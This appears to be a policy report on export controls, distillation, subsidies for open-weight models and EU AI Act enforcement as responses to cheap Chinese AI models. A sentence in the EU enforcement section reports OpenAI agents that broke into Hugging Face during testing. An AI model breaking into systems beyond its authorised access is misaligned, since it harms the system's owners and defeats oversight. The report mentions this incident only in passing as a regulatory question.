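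Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American chip rules. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 chips with the same rating just to serve its customers on one day in February 2025. Data centers that already provide this much computing have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.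 The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American-owned users.

The rule counts data centers together only if they are linked, so a Chinese developer might be able to rent a few hundred chips at each of several separate sites. This would work better for serving models than for training them, because training needs chips that constantly exchange data. So the rule will probably delay new models more than it raises the price of existing ones.

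Congress may soon write stricter limits into the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three measures:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to them. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
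- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar rules.

The first of these was already in the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Faisal reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three measures on December 3 and was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. They were still proposals at that point.

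### Action against distillation

Chinese developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by training on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which found that methods for doing this were becoming more sophisticated. The House committees cited federal findings that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models.

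So far, American developers have done most of the resisting of illicit extraction from their models. They can close suspicious accounts and show customers less of a model's reasoning. The House report urges the government to "impose costs on illicit extraction" as well.

The companies' safeguards may already be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and expected the new chip rule to push the release into early 2027 or later.

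If distillation becomes harder, a developer keeps its lead for longer after it releases a model. Rival systems would also be less alike, which could ease the rush to release that Choi and colleagues describe. But hiding a model's reasoning to prevent distillation hinders safety research, because outside researchers use that reasoning to study how the model reaches its answers.

### How much input limits slow Chinese developers

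Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Moonshot expected the interval to grow to a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing. The November rule is less strict than that, since it allows licences and smaller rentals.

Doubling the time between Kimi releases from six months to twelve would add only three months to the average American lead over Moonshot, assuming that American progress is steady and each Kimi model is five months behind the best American model when it comes out. The gap would grow from five months to eleven between six-monthly releases, averaging eight, and from five to seventeen between annual releases, averaging eleven. The lead over Chinese developers as a group would increase by less if DeepSeek or Alibaba released a model in between.

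A shortage of chips limits Moonshot. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. A company that is turning customers away has little reason to cut its prices. Chip controls may therefore have eased the price pressure on American developers more than an import duty could.

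The controls also do not block all access to banned chips. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Bloomberg reported a deal for 32 servers with banned chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*), but Moonshot disputes the documents behind the report. If they are genuine, they show that banned chips are available in China, though 32 servers with the usual eight chips each would hold only 256. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people smuggle computers with its chips into China.

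### What rivals might do with a longer lead

Chip controls raise one developer's computing costs, which can improve or worsen safety. The race model of Jensen and colleagues helps explain why. In the model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a small improvement helps most when two developers are level, and a wider gap gives both less reason to race. Controls can therefore weaken the incentive to race if they widen the gap, or strengthen it if they let a trailing developer catch up.

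The gap also changes how much each developer would lose in a disaster. A developer would suffer the direct harm and lose its chance of winning the prize. One that is unlikely to win has less to lose, so it has less reason to prevent a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where the direct harm to each developer equals half the value of the prize.

| Ratio of American to Chinese performance | Gain in chance of winning from 1% more performance | American developer's loss in a disaster | Chinese developer's loss in a disaster |
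|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.25 percentage points | 1.00 prizes | 1.00 prizes |
| 2 to 1 | 0.22 percentage points | 1.17 prizes | 0.83 prizes |
| 9 to 1 | 0.09 percentage points | 1.40 prizes | 0.60 prizes |

When the ratio rises from 1:1 to 2:1, the gain from racing falls by 11%, but the Chinese developer's loss in a disaster falls by 17%. At 9:1, the gain from racing is 64% lower than at 1:1, and the Chinese developer's loss is 40% lower. A control that opens a modest gap could therefore make a disaster more likely if any developer can cause one, even though the American developer becomes more careful. A control that puts the Chinese developer far behind is more likely to help. These figures are inferred from the formulas and leave out how developers would change their spending in response. Expensive chips could also lead a Chinese developer to do fewer safety tests.

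An extra three months would probably be a modest gap. The House committees reported that in September 2026 an American developer found Z.ai's newest model about as good at building cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from five months earlier. Z.ai is on the Entity List, a US government list of companies that need a licence to buy American technology, but years of restrictions have not put it far behind in this field.

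American developers also race each other, and restrictions on China would not change that. In Gan's model, cutting the number of racing labs from four to three lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 81% to 75%. A longer lead over China would not by itself trigger Anthropic's commitment to delay, because Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google.

A developer also doesn't have to spend its extra time on safety. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) suggested that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could use the time to keep professional customers and develop more valuable services. President Trump has cited America's large lead over China as a reason not to slow down.

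The new rule may make computing cheaper for American developers. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7% from $7.72 at the end of October. Developers could use the cheaper computing for safety tests or for faster capability research.

### How China could respond

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to make their models more efficient. On November 23, with GLM-5.5 delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. If that is right, GLM-5.4 should also be cheaper to run than those larger models, so restrictions meant to hold back Chinese developers may help them undercut American prices.

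The controls also give Chinese chipmakers more customers, as do Beijing's own restrictions on importing Nvidia's chips. According to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s that Washington licensed for China. So Chinese developers might not be able to buy many more American chips even if the United States relaxed its rules.

China can restrict exports as well. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, an AsiaOne report from that month, said the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and does not cover access through websites, apps or APIs. The controls would therefore not affect most of the cheap models on sale today.

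Stricter Chinese controls on future models could serve some of the same aims as American restrictions. If Beijing kept the best new models in China, American developers would face less competition from free models, and criminals elsewhere would have fewer powerful models to download. But outsiders would also find it harder to tell how advanced Chinese AI was. Anthropic's commitment to delay applies only if it has clear evidence of a lead, and it would be less likely to have that evidence.

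Chinese retaliation can also force the United States to back down. After the United States extended its export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies in September 2025, China announced worldwide controls on rare earths, metals required for many high-tech products. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* describes the truce that followed, in which both sides agreed to suspend their measures. The American suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026.

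American limits on investment may make Chinese developers more dependent on the state, as state money replaces foreign money. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of the most powerful AI systems. The state's larger part in DeepSeek's second funding round is consistent with this, but DeepSeek had no foreign investors to replace. State-owned capital already dominated Chinese venture funds in 2024, before the rule took effect, so the rule may have added to developers' dependence on the state but did not create it.

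### The case that restrictions only protect American companies

Critics say the restrictions would protect American developers from cheaper competition without making anyone safer. Different groups make parts of this argument. China's commerce ministry has warned Washington not to use distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, says businesses in many industries benefit from these models, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Both have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the price gap supports the alliance's point about costs.

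Others object on behalf of the chip industry. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defense bill that would not harm the industry. The ban on Blackwell sales would cost Nvidia little at first, since the company has already told investors to expect no revenue from China. The limits on chipmaking machines could hurt more because, according to Faisal, the Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

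The claim that restrictions would not improve safety is plausible for limits on the use of Chinese models. Such limits would send some money back to American developers without requiring those developers to spend any of it on safety. A ban on Chinese models would probably not have stopped OpenAI from shortening its testing in 2025, and OpenAI paused training in 2026 without such a ban.

The claim is weaker for restrictions on chips and distillation. Free models that can build cyberattacks are dangerous whatever American developers do, and delaying the next one by several months gives banks and software companies time to fix the flaws it could exploit, whether or not OpenAI or Anthropic spends more on safety.

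## Funding competing models with public money

A government can also respond to cheap Chinese models by helping its own developers offer cheap models. The first group of recommendations in the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report of November 2026 is "Build the American Alternative." The chairmen asked the Trump administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. They also wanted federal agencies to use those developers' products, to give private companies confidence in the products. Two months earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress that more American open models were key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

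This policy adds a competitor, unlike a duty or a ban. It would reduce dependence on China, which is the chairmen's main worry. But if cheap models make OpenAI and Anthropic spend less on safety, a cheap American model could have the same effect.

### What governments have offered

| Program | Public money | Status | Safety conditions for recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (US) | No sum in the sponsor's summary | Passed a House subcommittee on September 1, 2026 | None in the sponsor's summary |
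| House chairmen's proposal (US) | Federal computing, amount unspecified | Recommendation, November 2026 | None reported |
| Genesis Open Models Initiative (US) | No separate sum announced | Took first applications in August 2026 | Five stages of review, none specifically for safety |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Computing and data for researchers | Pilot since 2024; a House committee has approved a bill on its future | Early rounds favored research on safe and trustworthy AI |
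| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | €20.6 million of a €37.4 million budget | Began in February 2025 | EU rules on AI models apply |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Two public universities and a public supercomputer | Released in September 2025 | Its makers took account of EU transparency rules |

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would do more to promote American models than to pay for them. The Commerce Department would identify what prevents companies from using American open models and develop policies to help, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). It would also study whether models from "foreign adversaries" have adequate safeguards against misuse. But an American model would qualify for support based on who developed it and made it available, so a developer that had done no safety testing could apparently benefit.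 The bill may take a long time to pass. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports the largest American sum. This money supports AI for science across more than 15 agencies, so it is a poor measure of what the government spends on competing with DeepSeek. As part of the mission, the Department of Energy (2026) is producing open-weight models for fields such as biology and fusion. It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the American start-up Arcee. Outsiders can contribute data and tests, which the department reviews for scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness for evaluation, and technical integration before making a final selection.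 Reviewers could consider safety, but the department does not list it as a requirement.

Public computing programs mainly serve researchers. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the National Science Foundation's pilot gives researchers and educators computing power and data for their own AI experiments. The CREATE AI Act, which the committee approved in June 2026 (Govly, 2026), would also have the foundation provide models and testbeds. In August 2025, the foundation separately awarded $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, and Nvidia added $77 million.

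European budgets are small by comparison. OpenEuroLLM's entire budget is less than a sixth of what Z.ai spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

### Would companies build these models anyway?

Private companies are already producing American alternatives. The Jerusalem Post lists open-weight models from Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines. On December 1, 2026, less than two weeks after the chairmen's report, Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

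A subsidy may pay for work a company would have done anyway, which weakens the case for public money. If a developer planned to spend $80 million on an open model and the government gives it $100 million of computing for that model, the program may add only $20 million of work. The developer can spend its own $80 million on something else.

A government could instead encourage open models without paying for them. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed a legal safe harbor for open weights. A safe harbor typically protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. If this one did not make safety work a condition, it would remove one of the few financial reasons developers have to prevent harm to outsiders.

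### How much money it would take

The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, estimates that leading the field would take several clusters of at least 10,000 chips as good as Nvidia's H100. At $2 an hour per chip, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own similar chips, a 10,000-chip cluster would cost about $175 million a year and three would cost about $526 million, excluding staff and data.

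The US government can afford this amount, but it is only 0.15% of the $350 billion that four American technology companies invested in 2025. A program of that size could produce a strong open model, but it would be very unlikely to put a new developer ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why a modest subsidy could make AI less safe

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why the size of a subsidy matters. In that model, a leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose team A leads team B by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The table shows what happens if a subsidy raises one team's capability.

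| Subsidy | Position afterwards | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | A leads by 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B gains 0.2 | A leads by 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B gains 0.3 | Level | 0 |
| B gains 0.6 | B leads by 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B gains 0.8 | B leads by 0.5 | 1 |
| A gains 0.2 | A leads by 0.5 | 1 |

Helping the follower, team B, makes the race more dangerous until the two teams are level. After that, more help makes it safer, because B pulls ahead and can take care without losing its lead. The program would have to be very large to put B ahead, and a government that stopped halfway would have made the race more dangerous.

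The answer also depends on the tradeoff between safety and performance, which the Armstrong model leaves out. In one illustration by Jensen and colleagues, subsidizing neither developer was safest when the tradeoff was very strong, but subsidizing only the more productive developer was safest when it was somewhat weaker.

The chairmen's proposal would mostly help followers, since the leading American developers keep their best models closed. If the tradeoff is strong, that is the wrong group to help from the standpoint of safety. But a subsidy to a follower need not lower safety under any of these conditions:

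- The tradeoff is weak enough that developers keep investing in safety even when they are level.
- The recipient remains so far behind that the leaders do not change their plans.
- The recipient replaces an equally close rival. If an American open model took Moonshot's place as a close follower, the leaders would be under no more pressure than before.
- The recipient values safety for its own sake. The developers in the model value it only because a disaster would cost them something.

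At current funding levels, recipients will probably remain well behind the leaders, so the programs would have little effect on the frontier race. If a program did create another frontier developer, the extra competitor would make the race riskier, as in Gan's model.

### Paying for shared tests and tools

A government can attach safety conditions to its money, but recipients can get around many of them. Jensen and colleagues describe this problem as moral hazard, because developers can use the same computing to improve either safety or performance, and the government does not control which. They suggest studying contracts that give developers cheaper computing in return for a commitment to safety, but do not model them.

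Governments can limit the problem by funding tests and tools that every developer can use. A House draft bill would give CAISI, the government's AI testing center, $300 million over three fiscal years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve a separate bill on the center. Shared tests do not give one developer a lead over another, and government testers can use classified weapons information that companies do not have.

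Developers may still respond by doing less safety work themselves. Suppose a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 9 to 1, and free tools double the safety it gets from the same computing. If it changed nothing else, its odds would rise to 18 to 1. But in the Jensen model, with α at 0.5 and its capability and its rival's safety held fixed, the developer's best response is to cut its safety computing by about a third. Its odds then rise to only 14.7 to 1, so its chance of avoiding disaster goes from 90% to 93.6% instead of 94.7%.

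The tools are still worth having, even though the developer's safety budget falls. But the developer could lose more of the gain if it uses the saved computing to make its model more capable.

An inspector could detect this by comparing the developer's own testing staff and computing before and after the program began. A similar rule in American school funding requires federal money to supplement local spending, not replace it. The government would need to record a baseline before paying AI developers, because these companies publish little about their safety budgets.

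### Reserving computing for safety research

A government can also give developers chips that they may use only for safety research. Suppose a developer already uses 1,000 of its own chips for safety research and receives 600 more on that condition. It can use the 600 for safety and move 600 of its own to capability research. This meets the condition, but the developer still uses only 1,000 chips for safety and has 600 more for competing on capability.

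A grant of chips reserved for safety work guarantees an increase in that work only if it is larger than what the developer would have used for safety anyway. If the developer would have used 1,000 of its own chips, a grant of 1,500 would add at least 500. But the developer could still move all 1,000 of its own chips to capability work, so the grant might also intensify the race.

The diversion would show in records of how the developer used all its chips, but not in records of the public chips alone. Even full records could mislead, because a developer could label some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, as either safety or capability.

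It is simpler to give the computing to universities and nonprofits that do not train frontier models. These institutions have no large capability budget to expand, and they can study open-weight models without a developer's permission. The national research resource already serves them.

### Paying only after an outside review

The government can also hold back part of the money until independent reviewers have examined the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* recommends releasing public support in stages as AI projects meet targets. Its proposed targets are American jobs, patents and manufacturing, but the same mechanism could work for safety.

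A staged payment encourages safety work only if it exceeds the cost of qualifying for it. A start-up that would spend $20 million on extra safety work to collect $30 million has a reason to do it. If the work also delayed its model and cost it $15 million in sales, the start-up would do better to give up the payment. For OpenAI, $30 million is less than half a day's revenue. Staged payments therefore suit small developers that need public money, but would have little influence on the companies closest to the frontier.

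A recipient could tune its model to the reviewers' tests, do just enough to pass, and spend the rest of its safety budget on capability. A large gap between its scores on familiar and new tests would expose this, as would a safety team that shrank after the last payment. The recipient could also use its own money to train a more dangerous model that the review did not cover, so the contract should apply to all its most capable models. For an open-weight model, the review has to come before release, since nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

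### When other governments match the subsidy

Governments often subsidize what their rivals subsidize. *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Evenett, Jakubik, Martín and Ruta, 2024) found that when China, the EU or the United States subsidized a product, there was a 74% chance that another of the three would subsidize it within a year. Some of that is coincidence, because all three subsidize many products and respond to the same events.

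Semiconductor subsidies show how hard it is to tell whether governments are reacting to each other or to a shared problem. The United States passed its chip subsidies in August 2022. South Korea raised its tax credit for large chipmakers from 8% to 15% in 2023, the EU's chip law took effect in September 2023, and China began the third phase of its chip fund in 2024. But the EU had proposed its law six months before the American one passed, and a worldwide chip shortage had worried all of these governments.

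Shipbuilding is a clearer case. In 2002 the EU let its members pay shipyards up to 6% of the value of certain contracts if a South Korean yard was offering a lower price. The EU said it was responding to unfair Korean support. A WTO panel ruled against the scheme in 2005 because the EU had acted on its own instead of relying on the WTO's dispute process.

If China matched an American computing subsidy, neither country's developers would gain much on the other's. Both groups would have cheaper computing, which makes a disaster more likely when the tradeoff is strong. The United States would also find it harder to object to Chinese support, because free federal computing for selected developers would meet the same three tests for a subsidy.

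### Other side effects

Public funding would put more open-weight models into circulation. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter in favor of such models, concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer loses control of the weights on release. A model weaker than the best free one adds little danger. But the chairmen want an American model that can compete with the best Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that a federal agency had rated one of these, Z.ai's newest, as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. An American model that surpassed it at cyberattacks would give criminals a stronger tool than any open-weight model now available.

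Governments also tend to favor particular companies. Representative Zoe Lofgren compared federal stakes in companies such as Intel to the conduct of the Chinese Communist Party, according to Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*. Spreading the money more widely would reduce favoritism, but The ATOM Project argues that many small projects could not build leading models. A government that funds a developer, buys its products and tests its safety also has a reason to overlook bad results. Testers should therefore be independent of the officials who choose the recipients.

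Unsubsidized American developers would lose sales too, perhaps including some that Chinese developers could never have taken. Suppose a bank refuses to use Chinese models and spends $2.83 million a year on Claude Opus 5.5. If a subsidized American model could do the same work at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price, the bank would save $1.83 million a year by switching, and Anthropic would lose all $2.83 million in revenue. Mid-priced developers would again be most at risk of losing customers.

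## Requiring the same safety from every seller

Duties, bans and public funding change who sells AI models or at what price. A government can instead set a minimum level of safety for every model on its market, regardless of its developer or price.

Suppose two rival developers could each save $10 million and release a model six weeks sooner by skipping its safety tests. Without a rule, each has reason to fear that the other will skip them. If a rule makes both run the tests, testing puts neither at a disadvantage. A subsidy might still let one of them charge less, but the other could no longer respond by skipping its tests.

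The rule has to bind both developers, or the one it doesn't cover can skip the tests and gain six weeks on the other. If a regulator catches one in four developers that skip the tests, the fine also has to exceed $40 million to outweigh the $10 million saved by skipping them.

### What the EU requires of a cheap model

The European Union's AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including foreign ones that charge nothing. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. The European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, such as helping with large cyberattacks. The table is based on the Commission's *General FAQ*.

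| Duty | Ordinary models | Free and open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
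| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

An open licence therefore spares a developer some paperwork but none of the safety duties. Some open-weight models don't qualify even for that exemption, because guidelines from the European Commission (2025) exclude licences that restrict use above a certain scale. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably be excluded because it limits use by large cloud companies, while DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify.

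The threshold for systemic risk, which is based on training computation, leaves a bigger gap. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of weights active for each token, times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The efficient training that makes a model cheap can also keep it out of the strictest category. The Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, but the Commission has to make that case itself.

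### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen trains an open-weight model with 40 billion active weights on 50 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is over the threshold.

1. Once the developer knows that training will pass 10²⁵, it has at most two weeks to notify the Commission.
2. Before release, it has to appoint a representative in the EU, test the model and reduce the risks it finds.
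3. It uploads the weights to Hugging Face. This puts the model on the EU market, and the developer, not Hugging Face, is the "provider", the company answerable for the model.
4. A company in Munich downloads the weights, retrains them on medical text and sells a chatbot built on the result.

The Munich company's position depends mainly on how much it retrains the model. The guidelines suggest treating the company as the provider of a new model if its retraining uses more than a third of the original training computing, here 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, but most retraining uses far less.

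| What the Munich company does | Who is answerable for the model |
|---|---|
| Hosts the model unchanged | The Shenzhen developer |
| Retrains it lightly and builds a chatbot | The Shenzhen developer; the Munich company answers for the chatbot, and has to tell users that it is AI |
| Retrains it with more than 4 × 10²⁴ calculations | The Munich company, for the modified model |
| Builds a product on a model whose developer has clearly barred its use in the EU | The Munich company, for the whole model |

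In the last case, a company that did not train the model is responsible for the model's systemic risks. A foreign developer can pass its duties to its European users by adding a sentence to the licence. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the law, and the EU's top court could interpret it differently.

### Have Chinese developers complied?

A voluntary code of practice gives developers a simple way to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none of them Chinese. Meta is not on the list either, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that haven't signed may still comply in another way.

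Training-data summaries are better evidence, because every provider has to publish one. AIAL, an AI accountability lab in Dublin, found 39 summaries, only one of them from a Chinese provider, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab also rated most of them too vague to be useful, so the American developers often complied only minimally. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

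No Chinese developer appears to have left the EU because of the Act. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, described European companies moving towards Chinese models as enforcement began. Siemens, for example, was building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software.

### What the Commission can do about it

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. A spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

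The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its second-quarter rate of sales, OpenAI could owe about $800 million. For Z.ai, 3% would be only about $8.5 million, so its maximum would be €15 million. If Z.ai had a one-in-four chance of being caught skipping tests, its expected fine would be less than €4 million, far below the cost of the tests. A daily fine would be a stronger deterrent. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) described a US Senate bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, the penalty for one violation would exceed a $10 million saving after 40 days.

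The threat of losing the European market also affects some developers more than others. Alibaba has large European customers to lose, but a developer that gives its model weights away and earns nothing from European hosts has little reason to care. Those hosts could also keep using the copies they already have.

The Commission has begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal questions on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). But the most visible pressure has been on American developers. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On December 4, Reuters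 cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people for this work, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Uuk also noted that the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release. That exemption makes it unclear whether the Act covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Uuk also described an open letter warning that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU needs more capacity to verify. A developer willing to make a false declaration can still gain by skimping on safety.

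### When a weak rule makes products less safe

If the Commission cannot reach a foreign developer, it may be tempted to regulate the European companies that use its models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, explain how this can go wrong. In their model, a generalist builds an AI system and brings its safety to a level β₀. A specialist then adapts the system for one use and brings its safety to β₁. In the simplest version, the finished product earns revenue equal to its safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

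generalist's profit = δ·β₁ − β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)·β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue. With equal shares and no rule, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, because adding more would cost a firm more than its half of the extra revenue.

Suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to meet a safety level of 0.49. The generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will do all the safety work to stay in business. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without a rule.

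| Minimum | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60, specialist only | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the two firms split the revenue equally, the formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and that a minimum of 0.375 lowers it by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that some minimum lowers safety whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. A strict enough minimum on the specialist raises safety, but in the example it eliminates the specialist's profit.

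Setting a minimum for both firms works best. In the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without a rule. Each firm wants the other to add more safety but can't trust it to do so, and the rule requires both to do it. The higher earnings depend on customers paying for safety, so the firms would have no reason to welcome a rule on safeguards that protect only outsiders.

The effect of requiring a minimum level of safety only from European hosts depends on whether the foreign developer takes a share of their income. A developer that does, as Moonshot wants to do with large cloud companies, could respond by leaving more of the safety work to the hosts. The smaller its share, the narrower the range of minimums that backfire. At a 10% share, only minimums between 0.475 and 0.5 do. In the theoretical model, a developer that gives its AI model away and takes no share adds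 no safety even without a rule, so a rule on hosts cannot make it more careless. Regulating hosts of free AI models is therefore worthwhile, though it does nothing about criminals who run the models themselves.

The EU's rules cover both kinds of firm, but it has delayed those for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. National authorities also have to enforce many of the rules for hosts' products, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office to contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

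### Liability, purchasing and government tests

Liability law lets victims, as well as regulators, hold sellers responsible for unsafe products. From December 9, 2026, new EU product liability rules cover software, including AI. They apply to sellers from any country, and a European company that builds a free model into its product can be liable for the model's defects. But the rules exempt free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity, and they compensate only individuals. A bank that lost money to a hacker who used a free model could not claim under them. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and Uuk quoted a German member of the European Parliament who thinks the Commission has neglected the subject since.

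A large buyer can set its own minimum safety standard without a new law. A hospital system could refuse any model, American or Chinese, that fails a published set of tests. Unlike the bans the House committees proposed, this would give a Chinese developer a reason to improve its model. But regulators worry that some companies adopt Chinese AI without realizing it (Hodge, 2026, *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*). Buyers' standards would also do little to protect third parties.

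Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's help, since anyone can download them. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are already running Chinese models on secure machines. Published results would help buyers everywhere. But only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can test a model before release. Other governments have to wait until they can download it, and by then they can only warn people if it is dangerous.

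### China's own rules

The Chinese government has the power to set safety requirements for Chinese developers. It has regulated AI longer than most governments, but mainly to control information. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes rules that require companies to register algorithms and label AI-generated content. In April 2023, regulators proposed that developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs. After scholars and companies objected, regulators softened the final rules, issued in July. These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little to protect someone abroad who downloads a model's weights.

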